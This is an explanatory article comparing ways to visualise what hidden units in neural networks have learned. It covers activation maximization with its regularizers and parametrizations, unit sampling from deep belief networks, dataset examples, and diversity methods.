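# Comparing feature-visualisation techniques for deep networks: activation maximization, unit sampling and linear combinations of features

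## What does it mean to show what a hidden unit has learned?

Feature visualization produces images that show what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. The part is usually a single hidden unit, one of the many small computing elements between the network's input and output. Training adjusts these units automatically but does not label them, so a trained network may sort images very well even though its designers cannot say what any particular unit detects.

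Several different procedures produce pictures of what a hidden unit has learned. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) ran three of them on the same layer of the same network in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. The pictures had some similarities but differed in nature, and the team had no objective measure for ranking them. Ranking them is hard partly because "what a unit has learned" can mean more than one thing.

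### Units, weights and filters

A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below and hands a new list to the layer above. For images, the lowest list holds the brightness of every pixel. A typical layer, numbered k, as Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, sets it out, computes

hᵏ = sigmoid(bᵏ + Wᵏhᵏ⁻¹), where h⁰ = x is the input image.

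Each entry of hᵏ is the output of one unit. The unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the total, a, through the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), an S-shaped curve with values between 0 and 1. A lower unit excites the higher one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b.

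A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input. Papers differ on whether this is measured before or after the sigmoid. Erhan and colleagues measure it before, so in their work the activation is the unit's summed input plus its bias. The same input gives the highest activation either way, because the sigmoid is an increasing function. In practice, though, strongly positive sums are hard to tell apart after the sigmoid, because they all become values just below 1.

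The weights of a first-layer unit connect directly to the pixels, so they can be displayed as an image. In a network for 28 × 28 images, each first-layer unit has 784 weights. Plotting each weight at the position of its pixel, with white for positive, black for negative and grey for zero, for example, gives an image called the unit's filter. The unit's activation is b + w·x, a linear function of the input image x. Among all images of the same norm (the length of x as a vector, roughly its overall contrast), w·x is largest when x is a positive multiple of w. The filter is therefore also, up to scale, the input that activates the unit most.

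First-layer filters tend to be easy to recognise. In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng trained 200 units on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and many of the filters looked like pen strokes. When they trained 400 units on 14 × 14 patches of natural photographs, the filters were short oriented edges, close to the Gabor filters (small striped patches that fade towards the rim) that neuroscientists use to model simple cells in the visual cortex. Much larger networks show a similar pattern. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a study of one image-recognition network, reports that Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors make up most of the first layer in every vision model its authors had looked at. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) still put filters first in a lecture on ways to see what a vision model has learned.

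A second-layer unit's weights cannot be displayed as an image in the same way, because each weight corresponds to a first-layer unit rather than a pixel. A weight of 0.8 to unit 37 means little until we know what unit 37 detects. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about hidden layers generally, noting that anyone can read off a network's weights but that it is hard to determine what they represent.

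No single image of weights can describe a second-layer unit for every input, because a sigmoid separates the two layers. A first-layer unit whose output is already close to 1 passes on almost no further change, so the influence of any one pixel on the second-layer unit depends on the other pixels. If the layers were linear, multiplying their weight matrices together would describe the unit exactly in terms of pixels, since a stack of linear maps is itself a linear map.

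Judging a network by its first layer alone is also risky. Erhan and colleagues trained a network on natural image patches, and its first-layer filters looked poor. When they visualised the second layer, they found a mixture of Gabor-like and grating patterns. They admit that they might have dismissed the model if they had seen only the first layer.

### Three meanings of "learned"

In an invented example, a second-layer unit in a digit network has large positive weights to two first-layer units and negligible weights to the rest. One detects a flat bar across the top of the image, as in a 5 or a 7, and the other detects a small ring at the bottom, as in a 6 or an 8. Either is enough to activate the second-layer unit.

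Showing what a hidden unit has learned can mean showing the input that excites it most, the range of inputs on which it is active, or how it is wired to the layer below. For example, a second-layer unit might take its input from a bar detector and a ring detector, each with a certain weight. The input that excites it most may well be a bar and a ring with nothing else in the image, which is not a digit. But the unit is also active on ordinary 5s, 6s, 7s and 8s, which are complete digits with plenty of ink that has no effect on it. All three descriptions of the unit are correct, but a picture of one is a poor picture of the others. The wiring and the strongest input happen to look alike in this example, but they may not if some weights are inhibitory or the first-layer units are near saturation.

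Each method in the 2009 comparison shows one of these things. Activation maximization searches for the image that activates the unit most. Unit sampling holds the unit on while sampling images from a generative model, a model that can produce new inputs, to show the range of inputs that go with an active unit. The linear combination method shows how the unit is connected to the layer below by adding up that layer's filters, weighted by their connections to the unit. Lee and colleagues had already used linear combination to visualise second-layer units, but Erhan and colleagues believed that the other two methods were new.

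For a first-layer unit, two of the meanings coincide, because the filter is both the unit's incoming weights and the input that activates it most strongly. This is probably why researchers had little need to distinguish the two while they visualized only the first layer.

### Dataset examples

A simpler approach is to run every image in a dataset through the network, record the chosen unit's activation for each one, and look at the images with the highest activations. These are the unit's dataset examples, and they are the usual baseline for comparison with synthetic images. Because they are real, they cannot contain the strange patterns that an unrestricted search may produce. They show which input activates the unit most strongly, but only among the images in the dataset.

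Erhan and colleagues raised two problems with representing a unit by the examples that activate it most. Nothing determines how many examples to keep for each unit, and the examples still have to be combined to find what they have in common. Perhaps only some of the pixels contribute to the high activation, and it is not easy to tell which by looking. If the nine top images for a unit are all 7s, the unit might be responding to the bar, the slanted stem, the corner where they meet, or the blank area at the lower left.

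The complaint about number can be fairly answered. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, count diversity as a big advantage of dataset examples. A viewer can go down the sorted list to see what activates the unit moderately or weakly, whereas optimization, they note, generally yields a single extreme example. A long list is therefore useful, and where to cut it matters less. The complaint about common features is harder to answer, because a longer list only gives the viewer more to compare.

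This baseline led the Montreal team to activation maximization. They reasoned that a search for an input that strongly activates a unit could look beyond the training and test sets.

### The networks of the 2009 comparison

The comparison dates from a time when deep networks had just become practical. Before 2006, networks with several densely connected hidden layers usually did worse than shallow ones. (Convolutional networks, whose units each see only a small region of the image, were the exception.) Training the layers one at a time, without labels, changed this. Erhan and colleagues used two kinds of network trained this way, the deep belief network (DBN) and the stacked denoising auto-encoder (SDAE), each with three hidden layers.

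The building block of a DBN is the restricted Boltzmann machine, or RBM. It has a visible layer, which holds the pixels, and a hidden layer, with connections between the layers and none within them. An RBM is a probability model. To each joint setting of the pixels x and the hidden units h, all of them 0 or 1, it assigns an energy

E(x, h) = −b·x − c·h − h·Wx

and a probability proportional to e⁻ᴱ. Here b and c are the biases of the two layers and W holds the weights. Low energy means high probability, and the energy falls when a pixel and a hidden unit with a positive weight between them are on together.

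Suppose the image is fixed. The hidden units have no connections among themselves, so each is independent of the others. Switching hidden unit i from off to on lowers the energy by cᵢ + Wᵢx, where Wᵢ is the i-th row of W. The odds of "on" against "off" are therefore e raised to that amount, and this works out to

P(hᵢ = 1 | x) = sigmoid(cᵢ + Wᵢx).

That is the formula of an ordinary network unit. Fixing the hidden units instead and applying the same argument to pixel j gives

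P(xⱼ = 1 | h) = sigmoid(bⱼ + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼhᵢ).

Hidden unit i therefore uses the same row of weights, Wᵢ, both as a template to match against the image and as the pattern it contributes to the image when it is on. Pixels in natural photographs are not well described as 0 or 1, so a Gaussian distribution replaces the second formula, and an active hidden unit then adds its filter to the average image.

Gibbs sampling draws an image from an RBM by sampling the hidden units given the pixels, then the pixels given the hidden units, and repeating until the distribution of samples stabilizes. Training by contrastive divergence uses the same alternation. It measures how often a pixel and a hidden unit are on together when the visible layer holds a training image, measures this again after a short run of alternation, and changes the weight between them in proportion to the difference. According to Bengio,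 a single round often gives good results.

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, stacked these machines. They trained one RBM on images, froze its weights, passed the images up through it and used the resulting hidden values as the data for the next RBM. In the finished DBN only the top two layers keep the two-way connections of an RBM. Everything beneath them runs downwards, so with three hidden layers the model is

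P(x, h¹, h², h³) = P(x | h¹) P(h¹ | h²) P(h², h³).

To generate an image, one runs Gibbs sampling in the top two layers and then makes one pass down to the pixels. The 2006 network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, with ten extra units at the top for the digit labels. The team produced images of a chosen digit by holding its label unit on during sampling. They listed as one attraction of generative models that generating from the network lets one see what it has learned. Unit sampling applies the same idea to individual hidden units instead of labels.

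A trained DBN can also be run upwards, like any other network, to compute a unit's activation for a given image. But in the higher layers, this upward pass only approximates the probabilities that the generative model implies.

The SDAE starts from a different block. An auto-encoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input into a code, and a decoder, which tries to restore the input from the code. If the code has at least as many units as the input has pixels, the auto-encoder can succeed by mere copying and learn nothing of use. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, closed off that route by damaging the input first. Training on an image x goes as follows:

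1. Corrupt x at random to get C(x). The 2008 work set a fixed share of the pixels to zero; the 2009 comparison used salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces a random subset of pixels with coin flips.
2. Encode the damaged image: h = sigmoid(b + W C(x)).
3. Decode it: x̂ = sigmoid(c + Wᵀh), which in the 2009 version reuses the encoder's weights.
4. Compare x̂ with the clean image through the loss −Σᵢ [xᵢ log x̂ᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − x̂ᵢ)], and adjust W, b and c to reduce it.

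A network can restore a missing pixel only by using its statistical relationship to the surviving pixels. When Vincent and colleagues trained on uncorrupted digits, many of the filters were almost uniform grey patches, much like those of an untrained network. As they raised the share of destroyed pixels, more filters became blob and stroke detectors, and at the higher levels of corruption a few resembled whole characters. Once a layer is trained, the next layer trains on its output for clean images. The finished network runs on uncorrupted input.

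Erhan and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 2.5 million digits, made by elastically distorting MNIST images, and on 100,000 12 × 12-pixel patches of natural images. For the digits, they showed results from the unsupervised stage only, because they wanted to compare all the methods and one cannot sample from a DBN after fine-tuning it as a classifier.

RBMs and DBNs can generate inputs, but stacked auto-encoders in ordinary use cannot. Bengio considers this a disadvantage because there are no samples with which to check what the model has learned. The decoder will turn any code into an image, but the network does not model which codes are likely. Denoising auto-encoders are a partial exception. Vincent and colleagues proved that their training criterion is equivalent to maximizing a lower bound on the likelihood of a certain generative model. They also described a way to sample,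 which Bengio explains as corrupting a training image, encoding it, decoding it and drawing pixels from the result. Bengio finds this unsatisfying because it requires keeping the training set.

Erhan and colleagues treat unit sampling as unavailable for auto-encoders, so they could compare all three methods only on the DBN. Activation maximization requires only the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the input, and linear combination requires only the weights, so both work on either a DBN or an SDAE.

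## How does activation maximization find a unit's preferred input?

Activation maximization treats the picture of a unit as the solution to an optimization problem. Erhan and colleagues write the problem as

x* = arg max a(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, ‖x‖ is the norm of x, and ρ is a constant. The network's weights and biases stay fixed at their trained values. The image x* activates the unit most among all images with the same overall contrast.

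No formula gives x* for a unit above the first layer, so a computer has to search for it. Training already relies on backpropagation, which calculates how the network's error changes with each weight. Carried down to the pixels, the same calculation gives the gradient ∂a/∂x, which lists how fast the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter. The 2009 procedure for one unit runs as follows:

1. Draw every pixel of x at random, uniformly between 0 and 1.
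2. Run x up through the network and compute ∂a/∂x.
3. Take a step along the gradient: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
4. Rescale the image, x ← ρx/‖x‖, so that its norm equals the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

A single step size worked for all the units in a layer. The team ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. They did not force the pixels to stay between 0 and 1, so x* can contain values that no real digit has. Forcing them into that range made the digit pictures worse, and the team argued that a filter-like picture need not obey the same limits as an input image.

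### Why the norm has to be fixed

Without a limit on the input's norm, the problem often has no solution. A first-layer unit has the activation b + w·x, so doubling the contrast of an image doubles w·x, and the activation can grow without bound. In higher layers, sigmoids bound the activation, but a search can still keep approaching that bound by raising the contrast indefinitely. Fixing the norm means the search can raise the activation only by changing the image's pattern.

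For a first-layer unit, the procedure converges to ρw/‖w‖, a rescaled copy of the unit's filter w. The gradient is w for every image x, so each step adds ηw to x. This increases the component of x along w and leaves the rest unchanged. Rescaling then shrinks both parts by the same factor, so over many steps the rest shrinks toward zero.

For a higher unit, the gradient changes with the image. The search stops at an image x* that a step followed by rescaling leaves unchanged, which happens when the gradient at x* points in the same direction as x*. Close to x*, the unit therefore behaves roughly like a first-layer unit whose filter is a multiple of x*. This is a good reason to call x* the unit's "filter", as Erhan and colleagues do, but the description holds only near x*.

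Gradient ascent may also reach different end points from different starts, because the activation of a higher-layer unit is a non-convex function that may have many peaks. On digits and 12 × 12 patches, most of the nine starts gave roughly the same picture, but on 20 × 20 patches the search no longer settled on a single picture.

### Choosing what to maximize

The search can maximize any quantity that varies smoothly with the pixels, and the choice of quantity affects the resulting image. One reason to maximize a unit's value before the sigmoid is that the sigmoid multiplies the gradient by s(1 − s), where s is the unit's output. This factor is close to zero when s is near 0 or 1, so the steps become tiny.

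In a classifier, the last layer has one unit per class, and the softmax function turns the units' activations aᵢ into probabilities, sᵢ = exp(aᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(aⱼ). Maximizing aᵢ alone can excite other units too. For example, an image that maximizes the "hartebeest" unit is likely to strongly excite the unit for "impala", another antelope, according to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method. Maximizing sᵢ instead favours images that excite unit i more than the other units. However, *Feature Visualization* reports that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to suppress the other classes, and that maximizing raw activations produced better-looking images. The raw activation is the better target for learning what excites a unit, while the softmax probability is better for learning what distinguishes its class from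 the others.

A convolutional network repeats the same unit at every position in the image, and the full set of copies is called a channel. Activation maximization can target either one copy or the whole channel. *Feature Visualization* maximizes the channel for most of its pictures, which rewards an image for repeating the pattern across the frame. The repetition in these pictures therefore doesn't show how many copies of the pattern a single unit needs.

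### Noise in large image networks

The largest images in the 2009 comparison had 784 pixels. CaffeNet, a classifier trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, takes colour images of 227 × 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. Plain gradient ascent on a network of this size usually produces noise. In one example from the 2019 survey, maximizing CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit from a random starting image produces an image that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like fine-grained noise to a person.

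Fixing the norm does not prevent this. Shuffling a photograph's pixels produces static with exactly the same norm, so the constraint allows both, and static can activate a unit strongly. Suppose the unit is roughly linear around some image, with gradient g. Changing every pixel by a tiny amount δ, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, raises the activation by about δΣ|gᵢ|. The sum has 154,587 terms, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, point to this locally linear behaviour to explain why so many unnatural images cause extreme activations.

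Linearity explains why unnatural images can strongly activate a unit, but not why those images are so fine-grained. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively trace the fine detail to the first layer of a convolutional network. On ImageNet photographs, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies (the broadest stripes) had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five with the highest frequencies. For both kinds to influence a second-layer unit equally, the connections from the fine filters may have to be much stronger. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same connections, so each step would change fine detail more than broad patterns.

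*Feature Visualization* attributes the noise partly to strided convolutions and pooling, operations that shrink a layer by skipping positions or merging neighbours. The gradient passes back through them unevenly and picks up a checkerboard pattern. The two explanations are compatible, and neither is established. Either way, the search has worked, because the unit does respond strongly to the noise, but the noise is a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

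Researchers deal with the noise by favouring images that look more natural. They either subtract a penalty R(x), called a regularizer, or apply a correction r to the image after each step:

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)], or x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x).

The rescaling in the 2009 procedure is already a correction of the second kind. Any such correction adds information that did not come from the unit, and anyone reading the resulting image needs to know what it added.

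### Penalties and blurring

The mildest remedy shrinks every pixel slightly towards zero after each step, r(x) = (1 − θ)x, where zero represents the average ImageNet image. This stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. A related penalty, R(x) = λΣ|xᵢ|^α, penalises extreme values more heavily as α grows. Both methods set the image's contrast, so a pale image does not indicate a weakly tuned unit. They do little to improve the image's colours, and if the shrinking is too strong, the search fails.

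Yosinski and colleagues also set unimportant pixels to zero, because even pixels far from the main object have some gradient and gradually fill up with pattern. One version blanks the pixels with the smallest values. Another blanks those that contribute least to the activation, estimating each pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient, summing over the three colour channels and taking the absolute value. After trying 300 random combinations of settings, they kept four that complemented each other. One of the four blanks 90% of the pixels, which leaves sparse outlines. The blanking creates the empty background, and the unit may well respond to an object's surroundings too.

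Total variation targets the noise more directly. A common form adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ √[(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²].

A row of ten pixels that rises from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, whether it jumps once or climbs gradually. If the pixels alternate between 0 and 1, the total is 9. The penalty is therefore small for a sharp outline but large for fine stripes, including real ones in fur or fabric. Images made with it typically have flat areas with crisp borders.

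Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, apply total variation as a separate stage. After each gradient step, they run another 100 iterations to find a smoother image close to the current one. They judged the results from total variation alone to be as good as those that also used random shifts.

Blurring the image every few steps is simpler. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies a wave of angular frequency k by about exp(−σ²k²/2). A blur with a width of one pixel preserves only about 1% of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, but 98% of a wave 30 pixels long. Yosinski and colleagues made most of their pictures with a blur of this width every fourth step and a very slight shrinking. Unlike total variation, blurring removes outlines along with the noise, which makes these pictures soft. In the multifaceted work, Nguyen and colleagues reduced this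 effect by starting with a strong blur and weakening it during the search. They also used random shifts.

Smoothing improves an image's texture but not its composition. A picture for "ostrich" may contain several heads and no body. A gradient step can raise the activation by strengthening an existing ostrich or by starting another, and the gradient combines both changes. To favour a single object, the same team first made a heavily smoothed image, which tends to contain one blurry central object, and then sharpened mainly the middle. The resulting pictures had far fewer duplicates, but the object's position, and partly the number of objects, then reflect the search schedule.

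### Random shifts and rotations

A different remedy is to ask for an image that still excites the unit after small changes. The search then maximizes the average activation over random transformations τ,

x* = arg max E[a(τ(x))],

by applying a fresh random transformation before every step. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. Patterns that depend on exact alignment with the network's grid lose their effect when the image moves, so they no longer pay.

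For a first-layer unit, the average of w·τ(x) over random shifts τ equals w̄·x, where w̄ is the filter averaged over the corresponding opposite shifts. The search therefore ends at a blurred copy of the filter instead of the filter itself, and a thin pen stroke averaged over 16 pixels in every direction is barely recognisable. The shifts do much less damage when the target is a channel, because a shifted pattern excites a neighbouring copy of the unit.

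Rotation has a similar effect. Even if a unit responded only to exactly vertical lines, the search would favour an image that activates it across ten degrees of tilt, so the picture would not show how narrowly tuned the unit is.

### Searching in the Fourier domain

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions, and the Fourier transform, F, computes how much of each wave the image contains. *Feature Visualization* uses this to change the variables of the search. Instead of adjusting pixels, the search adjusts a list of wave coefficients z, and the image is

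x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the fixed weights w are larger for low frequencies. The weights counteract the imbalance of natural images, whose energy lies mostly in broad waves.

Plain gradient ascent on z applies the weights twice, once in computing the gradient and once in converting z to an image. For the same gradient, each wave in the image then changes at a speed proportional to w², so halving the weight quarters the speed. Fine detail therefore forms more slowly than broad shapes. Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the method measures these correlations in the training set and transforms the colour channels to remove them from the search variables.

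This change affects which peak the search reaches from a given start. Unlike a penalty, it does not rule out any image or make one peak higher than another. The experiments did not show whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. The images kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that the search was slow and had not finished. But the pictures still had less high-frequency noise when all other remedies were turned off. The remedy therefore partly determines which of the unit's possible pictures a reader sees, even though the plain search could have reached any of them.

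### Fixing the magnitudes and searching the phases

The Fourier method works less well on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) tests it on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets each patch use information from the others. The team made ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged their spectra. The pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. The team did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and suspects that boosting the low frequencies is not enough for very deep networks.

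Their method, MACO, turns the preference for natural frequencies into a strict constraint. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude r, the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and searches only the phases:

φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))], with r = E|F(x)| over natural images.

The picture is F⁻¹(r e^{iφ*}). Fel and colleagues vary the phases because experiments show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The method halves the number of variables, has no penalty weight to tune, and needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

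MACO is in a way a stricter version of the 2009 constraint, since it sets the contrast of each frequency separately, while Erhan and colleagues set only the total contrast. The squared norm of an image is proportional to the sum of its squared Fourier magnitudes, so fixing all the magnitudes also fixes the norm.

A first-layer unit is again the simplest example of the constraint's effect. Its activation is largest when every wave in the image lines up with the same wave in the filter. Without its random transformations, MACO would therefore return an image with the filter's phases and the magnitudes of an average photograph. It could not reproduce a filter that was a pure grating, with all its energy at one frequency, because every MACO image has the same balance of coarse and fine detail, whichever unit it depicts.

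Fel and colleagues describe the method as free of any parametric image model. This is true in that they don't train a generator, but half of the numbers that define the picture still come from photographs.

They used MACO on the class outputs of two vision transformers and on channels at four depths of one of them, FlexiViT. They also used it to visualize directions instead of single units. A direction d is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, and its activation is d·h(x), where h(x) lists the layer's activations for input x. They found these directions with a method that breaks down a layer's activity into recurring "concepts", and published pictures of the most important concepts for all 1,000 classes of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network.

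Activation maximization also works on sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity with a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. In a common design, a feature's activation is max(0, e·h(x) + c), where h(x) is the layer's activity, e is the feature's list of input weights and c is its bias. A search from random noise will usually start where the feature is off and the gradient is zero, so it cannot make progress. Maximizing e·h(x) + c directly avoids this problem, and the 2009 search maximized the activation before the sigmoid for the same reason. The search still needs one of the remedies above, and the resulting picture will include whatever that remedy adds.

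### Searching the inputs of an image generator

The remedies so far use simple facts about photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a whole network trained to produce them. Their generator G takes a code y, a list of 4,096 numbers, and outputs an image. The search changes the code instead of the pixels:

y* = arg max [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖], with λ = 0.005.

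Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit to the image, then through the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed. The resulting image is G(y*), so the search can find only images the generator can produce.

The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations they caused in CaffeNet's sixth layer. Each image it produced had to be close to the original photograph, cause similar activations in CaffeNet's fifth layer, and fool a separate network trained to tell generated images from real ones. Limiting each number in the generator's input code to a range based on the codes of real photographs improved the images substantially. Codes from lower convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, perhaps because each number in them controls only a small area and nothing coordinates the whole image.

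The pictures are far more realistic than earlier ones, which makes them harder to interpret. *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts of a picture came from the unit and which came from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of normal ImageNet images and 1,000 of altered ones. They cut the images into quarters and rearranged them for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. The generator was the same as before and had not been trained on altered images, but the pictures for the altered classes still showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail.

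The team also tested how the training photographs affect composition. Pictures for some classes, such as "school bus", tended not to show the whole object in a standard view. Only 2% of the school bus training photographs showed such a view, compared with 31% for "table lamp". The team moved the standard-view photographs from five such classes into classes of their own and trained a new network. The pictures for the new classes' units then showed standard views.

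These experiments are good evidence that layout, colour and sharpness can come from the unit, but they do not show where a particular detail in a particular picture comes from. The team argues, for instance, that grass in a synthetic picture for "lawn mower" makes it more likely that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained on photographs may also add grass because it so often surrounds a mower. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the unit's contribution from the generator's. That seems too strong given the altered-image tests, though those tests required training new networks, which nobody can do for every picture.

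The generator also drew human and animal faces badly, so a missing face is only weak evidence that a unit doesn't respond to faces. Image quality fell for networks built differently from CaffeNet, and fell further for ResNet than for GoogLeNet, which is more similar to CaffeNet. The team chose the settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how recognizable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit, so a clear image from this method is not necessarily the one that activates the unit most.

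### Units with several preferred inputs

A single image is misleading if the unit's activation has several separate peaks, or modes. Erhan and colleagues suggested running the search from several starting points, then averaging the results, keeping the best one or showing them all. However, the average of two good images may be a poor one. Showing all the results helps only if the searches reach different peaks, and Nguyen and colleagues noted in their 2019 survey that searches from different random images often produce similar images. Similar results may mean that the unit has one peak, or only that one peak is much easier to reach.

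Multifaceted visualization chooses the starts from photographs. For a class unit, Nguyen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and record the 4,096 activations that each causes in the network's seventh layer.
2. Compress these lists to 50 numbers, then to two, keeping similar images close together.
3. Divide the resulting map into ten clusters.
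4. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Start a separate search from each average.

For a hidden unit, the method starts with the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate it most. For the "movie theater" unit, the method produced pictures of rows of seats and of the facade by day and by night. The pictures showed no noticeable variety for units in the first two layers, but variety increased from the third layer on.

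The photographs supply mainly the colours and the broad layout. When the team started from a blend of two photographs, the search usually moved to one type of image or the other and redrew details such as the number of ostriches. Sometimes the search ended far from its starting image. Starting from stuffed peppers, it produced a whole pepper, which could mean that stuffing does not affect the unit or only that whole peppers have a wider basin of attraction (the region from which the search climbs to the same peak). For one sixth-layer unit, the search produced something like a turtle with goggles even when it started from human faces or cars, although photographs of both excite the unit. The researchers also choose the number of clusters, so ten pictures do not imply that a unit has ten modes.

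The approach in *Feature Visualization* needs no photographs. It optimizes several images together and rewards them for being different. For each image it computes a table G, whose entry Gᵢⱼ multiplies the activations of channels i and j at every position and adds up the products. The table records which channels are active together but not where, so moving the same object to another corner does not count as a difference. The search then maximizes the activations plus a diversity term,

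C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (Gₐ·G_b)/(‖Gₐ‖‖G_b‖),

which is highest when the tables of the images are least alike.

In one case, the ordinary search gave a picture like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Real images broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. But the diversity term, which pushes the pictures to differ, can add unrelated details, including eyes, so it may be the source of a feature that appears in only one picture.

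Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018, *Diverse feature visualizations*) also optimize a set of images to activate a unit strongly while differing from each other. They found that methods relying on different starting points or random sampling underestimate the variety of images that activate a unit, even in fairly low layers. The low layers may therefore be less uniform than the multifaceted pictures suggest.

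### Tracing how far the image can change

Separate images do not show which changes to the input a unit is insensitive to. *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, a talk by Erhan on work in progress, presented tools for visualizing the "invariance manifold" of units in the upper layers. The idea is to start at the optimum and follow changes to the input that barely affect the unit's activation.

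*Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* describes one way to do this for any network, extending a method by Berkes and Wiskott. It starts at x* and approximates the activation nearby with a second-order expansion. Suppose that the image moves a small distance t along the sphere ‖x‖ = ρ, in a direction u of length 1 at right angles to x*. The gradient at x* points along x*, so there is no first-order change, and the activation becomes approximately

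a(x*) + ½t²(uᵀHu − ‖g‖/ρ),

where g is the gradient at x* and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The term ‖g‖/ρ is the same in every direction. What distinguishes one direction from another is uᵀHu, and the eigenvectors of H, restricted to directions along the sphere, sort them. Those with the largest eigenvalues are the changes that lower the activation least, and moving back and forth along one of them gives a short film of what the unit tolerates. Those with the lowest eigenvalues are the changes to which it is most sensitive.

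A first-layer unit has H = 0, so its activation falls equally fast in every direction and it has no special invariances. Any difference between directions in a higher unit therefore comes from the nonlinear layers below it. But the expansion holds only close to x*. For the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, it could show how a cat's face can change before the activation drops, but not a path from the cat to the car.

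## How are inputs sampled from a unit, and what do the samples show?

Unit sampling uses a deep belief network (DBN), whose top two layers form a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), to draw images that are typical when a given unit is active. Activation maximization instead looks for extreme inputs, even when it returns several.

### Holding one unit on

To sample unit i of layer j, Erhan and colleagues keep only the first j layers of the network. For a second-layer unit in a three-layer DBN, they leave out the third layer, so layers 1 and 2 become the top RBM. Let h be the state of layer j and v the state of the layer below it. The procedure is:

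1. Give all the units random states, then set hᵢ to 1.
2. Sample every unit of v given h.
3. Sample every unit of h given v, except hᵢ, which stays at 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. After every 100 rounds, take the current v and sample each lower layer from the one above it, down to the pixels. The result is one sample.

For a first-layer unit, v is already the image, so there is nothing further to pass down.

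In step 2, unit m of the lower layer turns on with probability

P(vₘ = 1 | h) = sigmoid(bₘ + Wᵢₘ + Σ_{k≠i} Wₖₘhₖ).

Since hᵢ is held on, the weight Wᵢₘ acts as a constant addition to the bias bₘ. Holding the unit on is therefore the same as deleting it from the RBM and adding its weights to the biases of the layer below. Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary Gibbs sampling in this altered RBM, so in the long run they produce each state with the correct probability. The unit's own bias affects how often the unit turns on, but not what the images look like when it is on.

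The samples come from a distribution that Erhan and colleagues write as pⱼ(x | hᵢⱼ = 1), where the subscript on p records that only j layers take part. In plainer notation it is p(x | unit on), and its mean is

E[x | unit on] = Σₓ x p(x | unit on) ≈ (x₁ + … + x_N)/N,

where x₁ to x_N are the samples. A unit can be represented either by a set of samples or by this average image. According to Erhan and colleagues, the number of samples is essentially the only setting to choose. In practice the number of rounds between samples matters too, because images taken too close together are nearly copies of one another.

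### From class labels to hidden units

Unit sampling grew out of the digit network of Hinton and colleagues, who held a label on instead of a hidden unit. They ran 1,000 rounds between samples, ten times as many as in the 2009 procedure. They also started the chain from an image of random black and white pixels and looked at its state every 20 rounds to see how it developed.

The last step down to the pixels can produce probabilities instead of sampled black or white values. According to the University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies*, the movies of this network show each pixel's probability of being on. This avoids the speckle that sampling each pixel would add. Averaging the probabilities also gives a steadier estimate of the mean than averaging the same number of black-and-white images.

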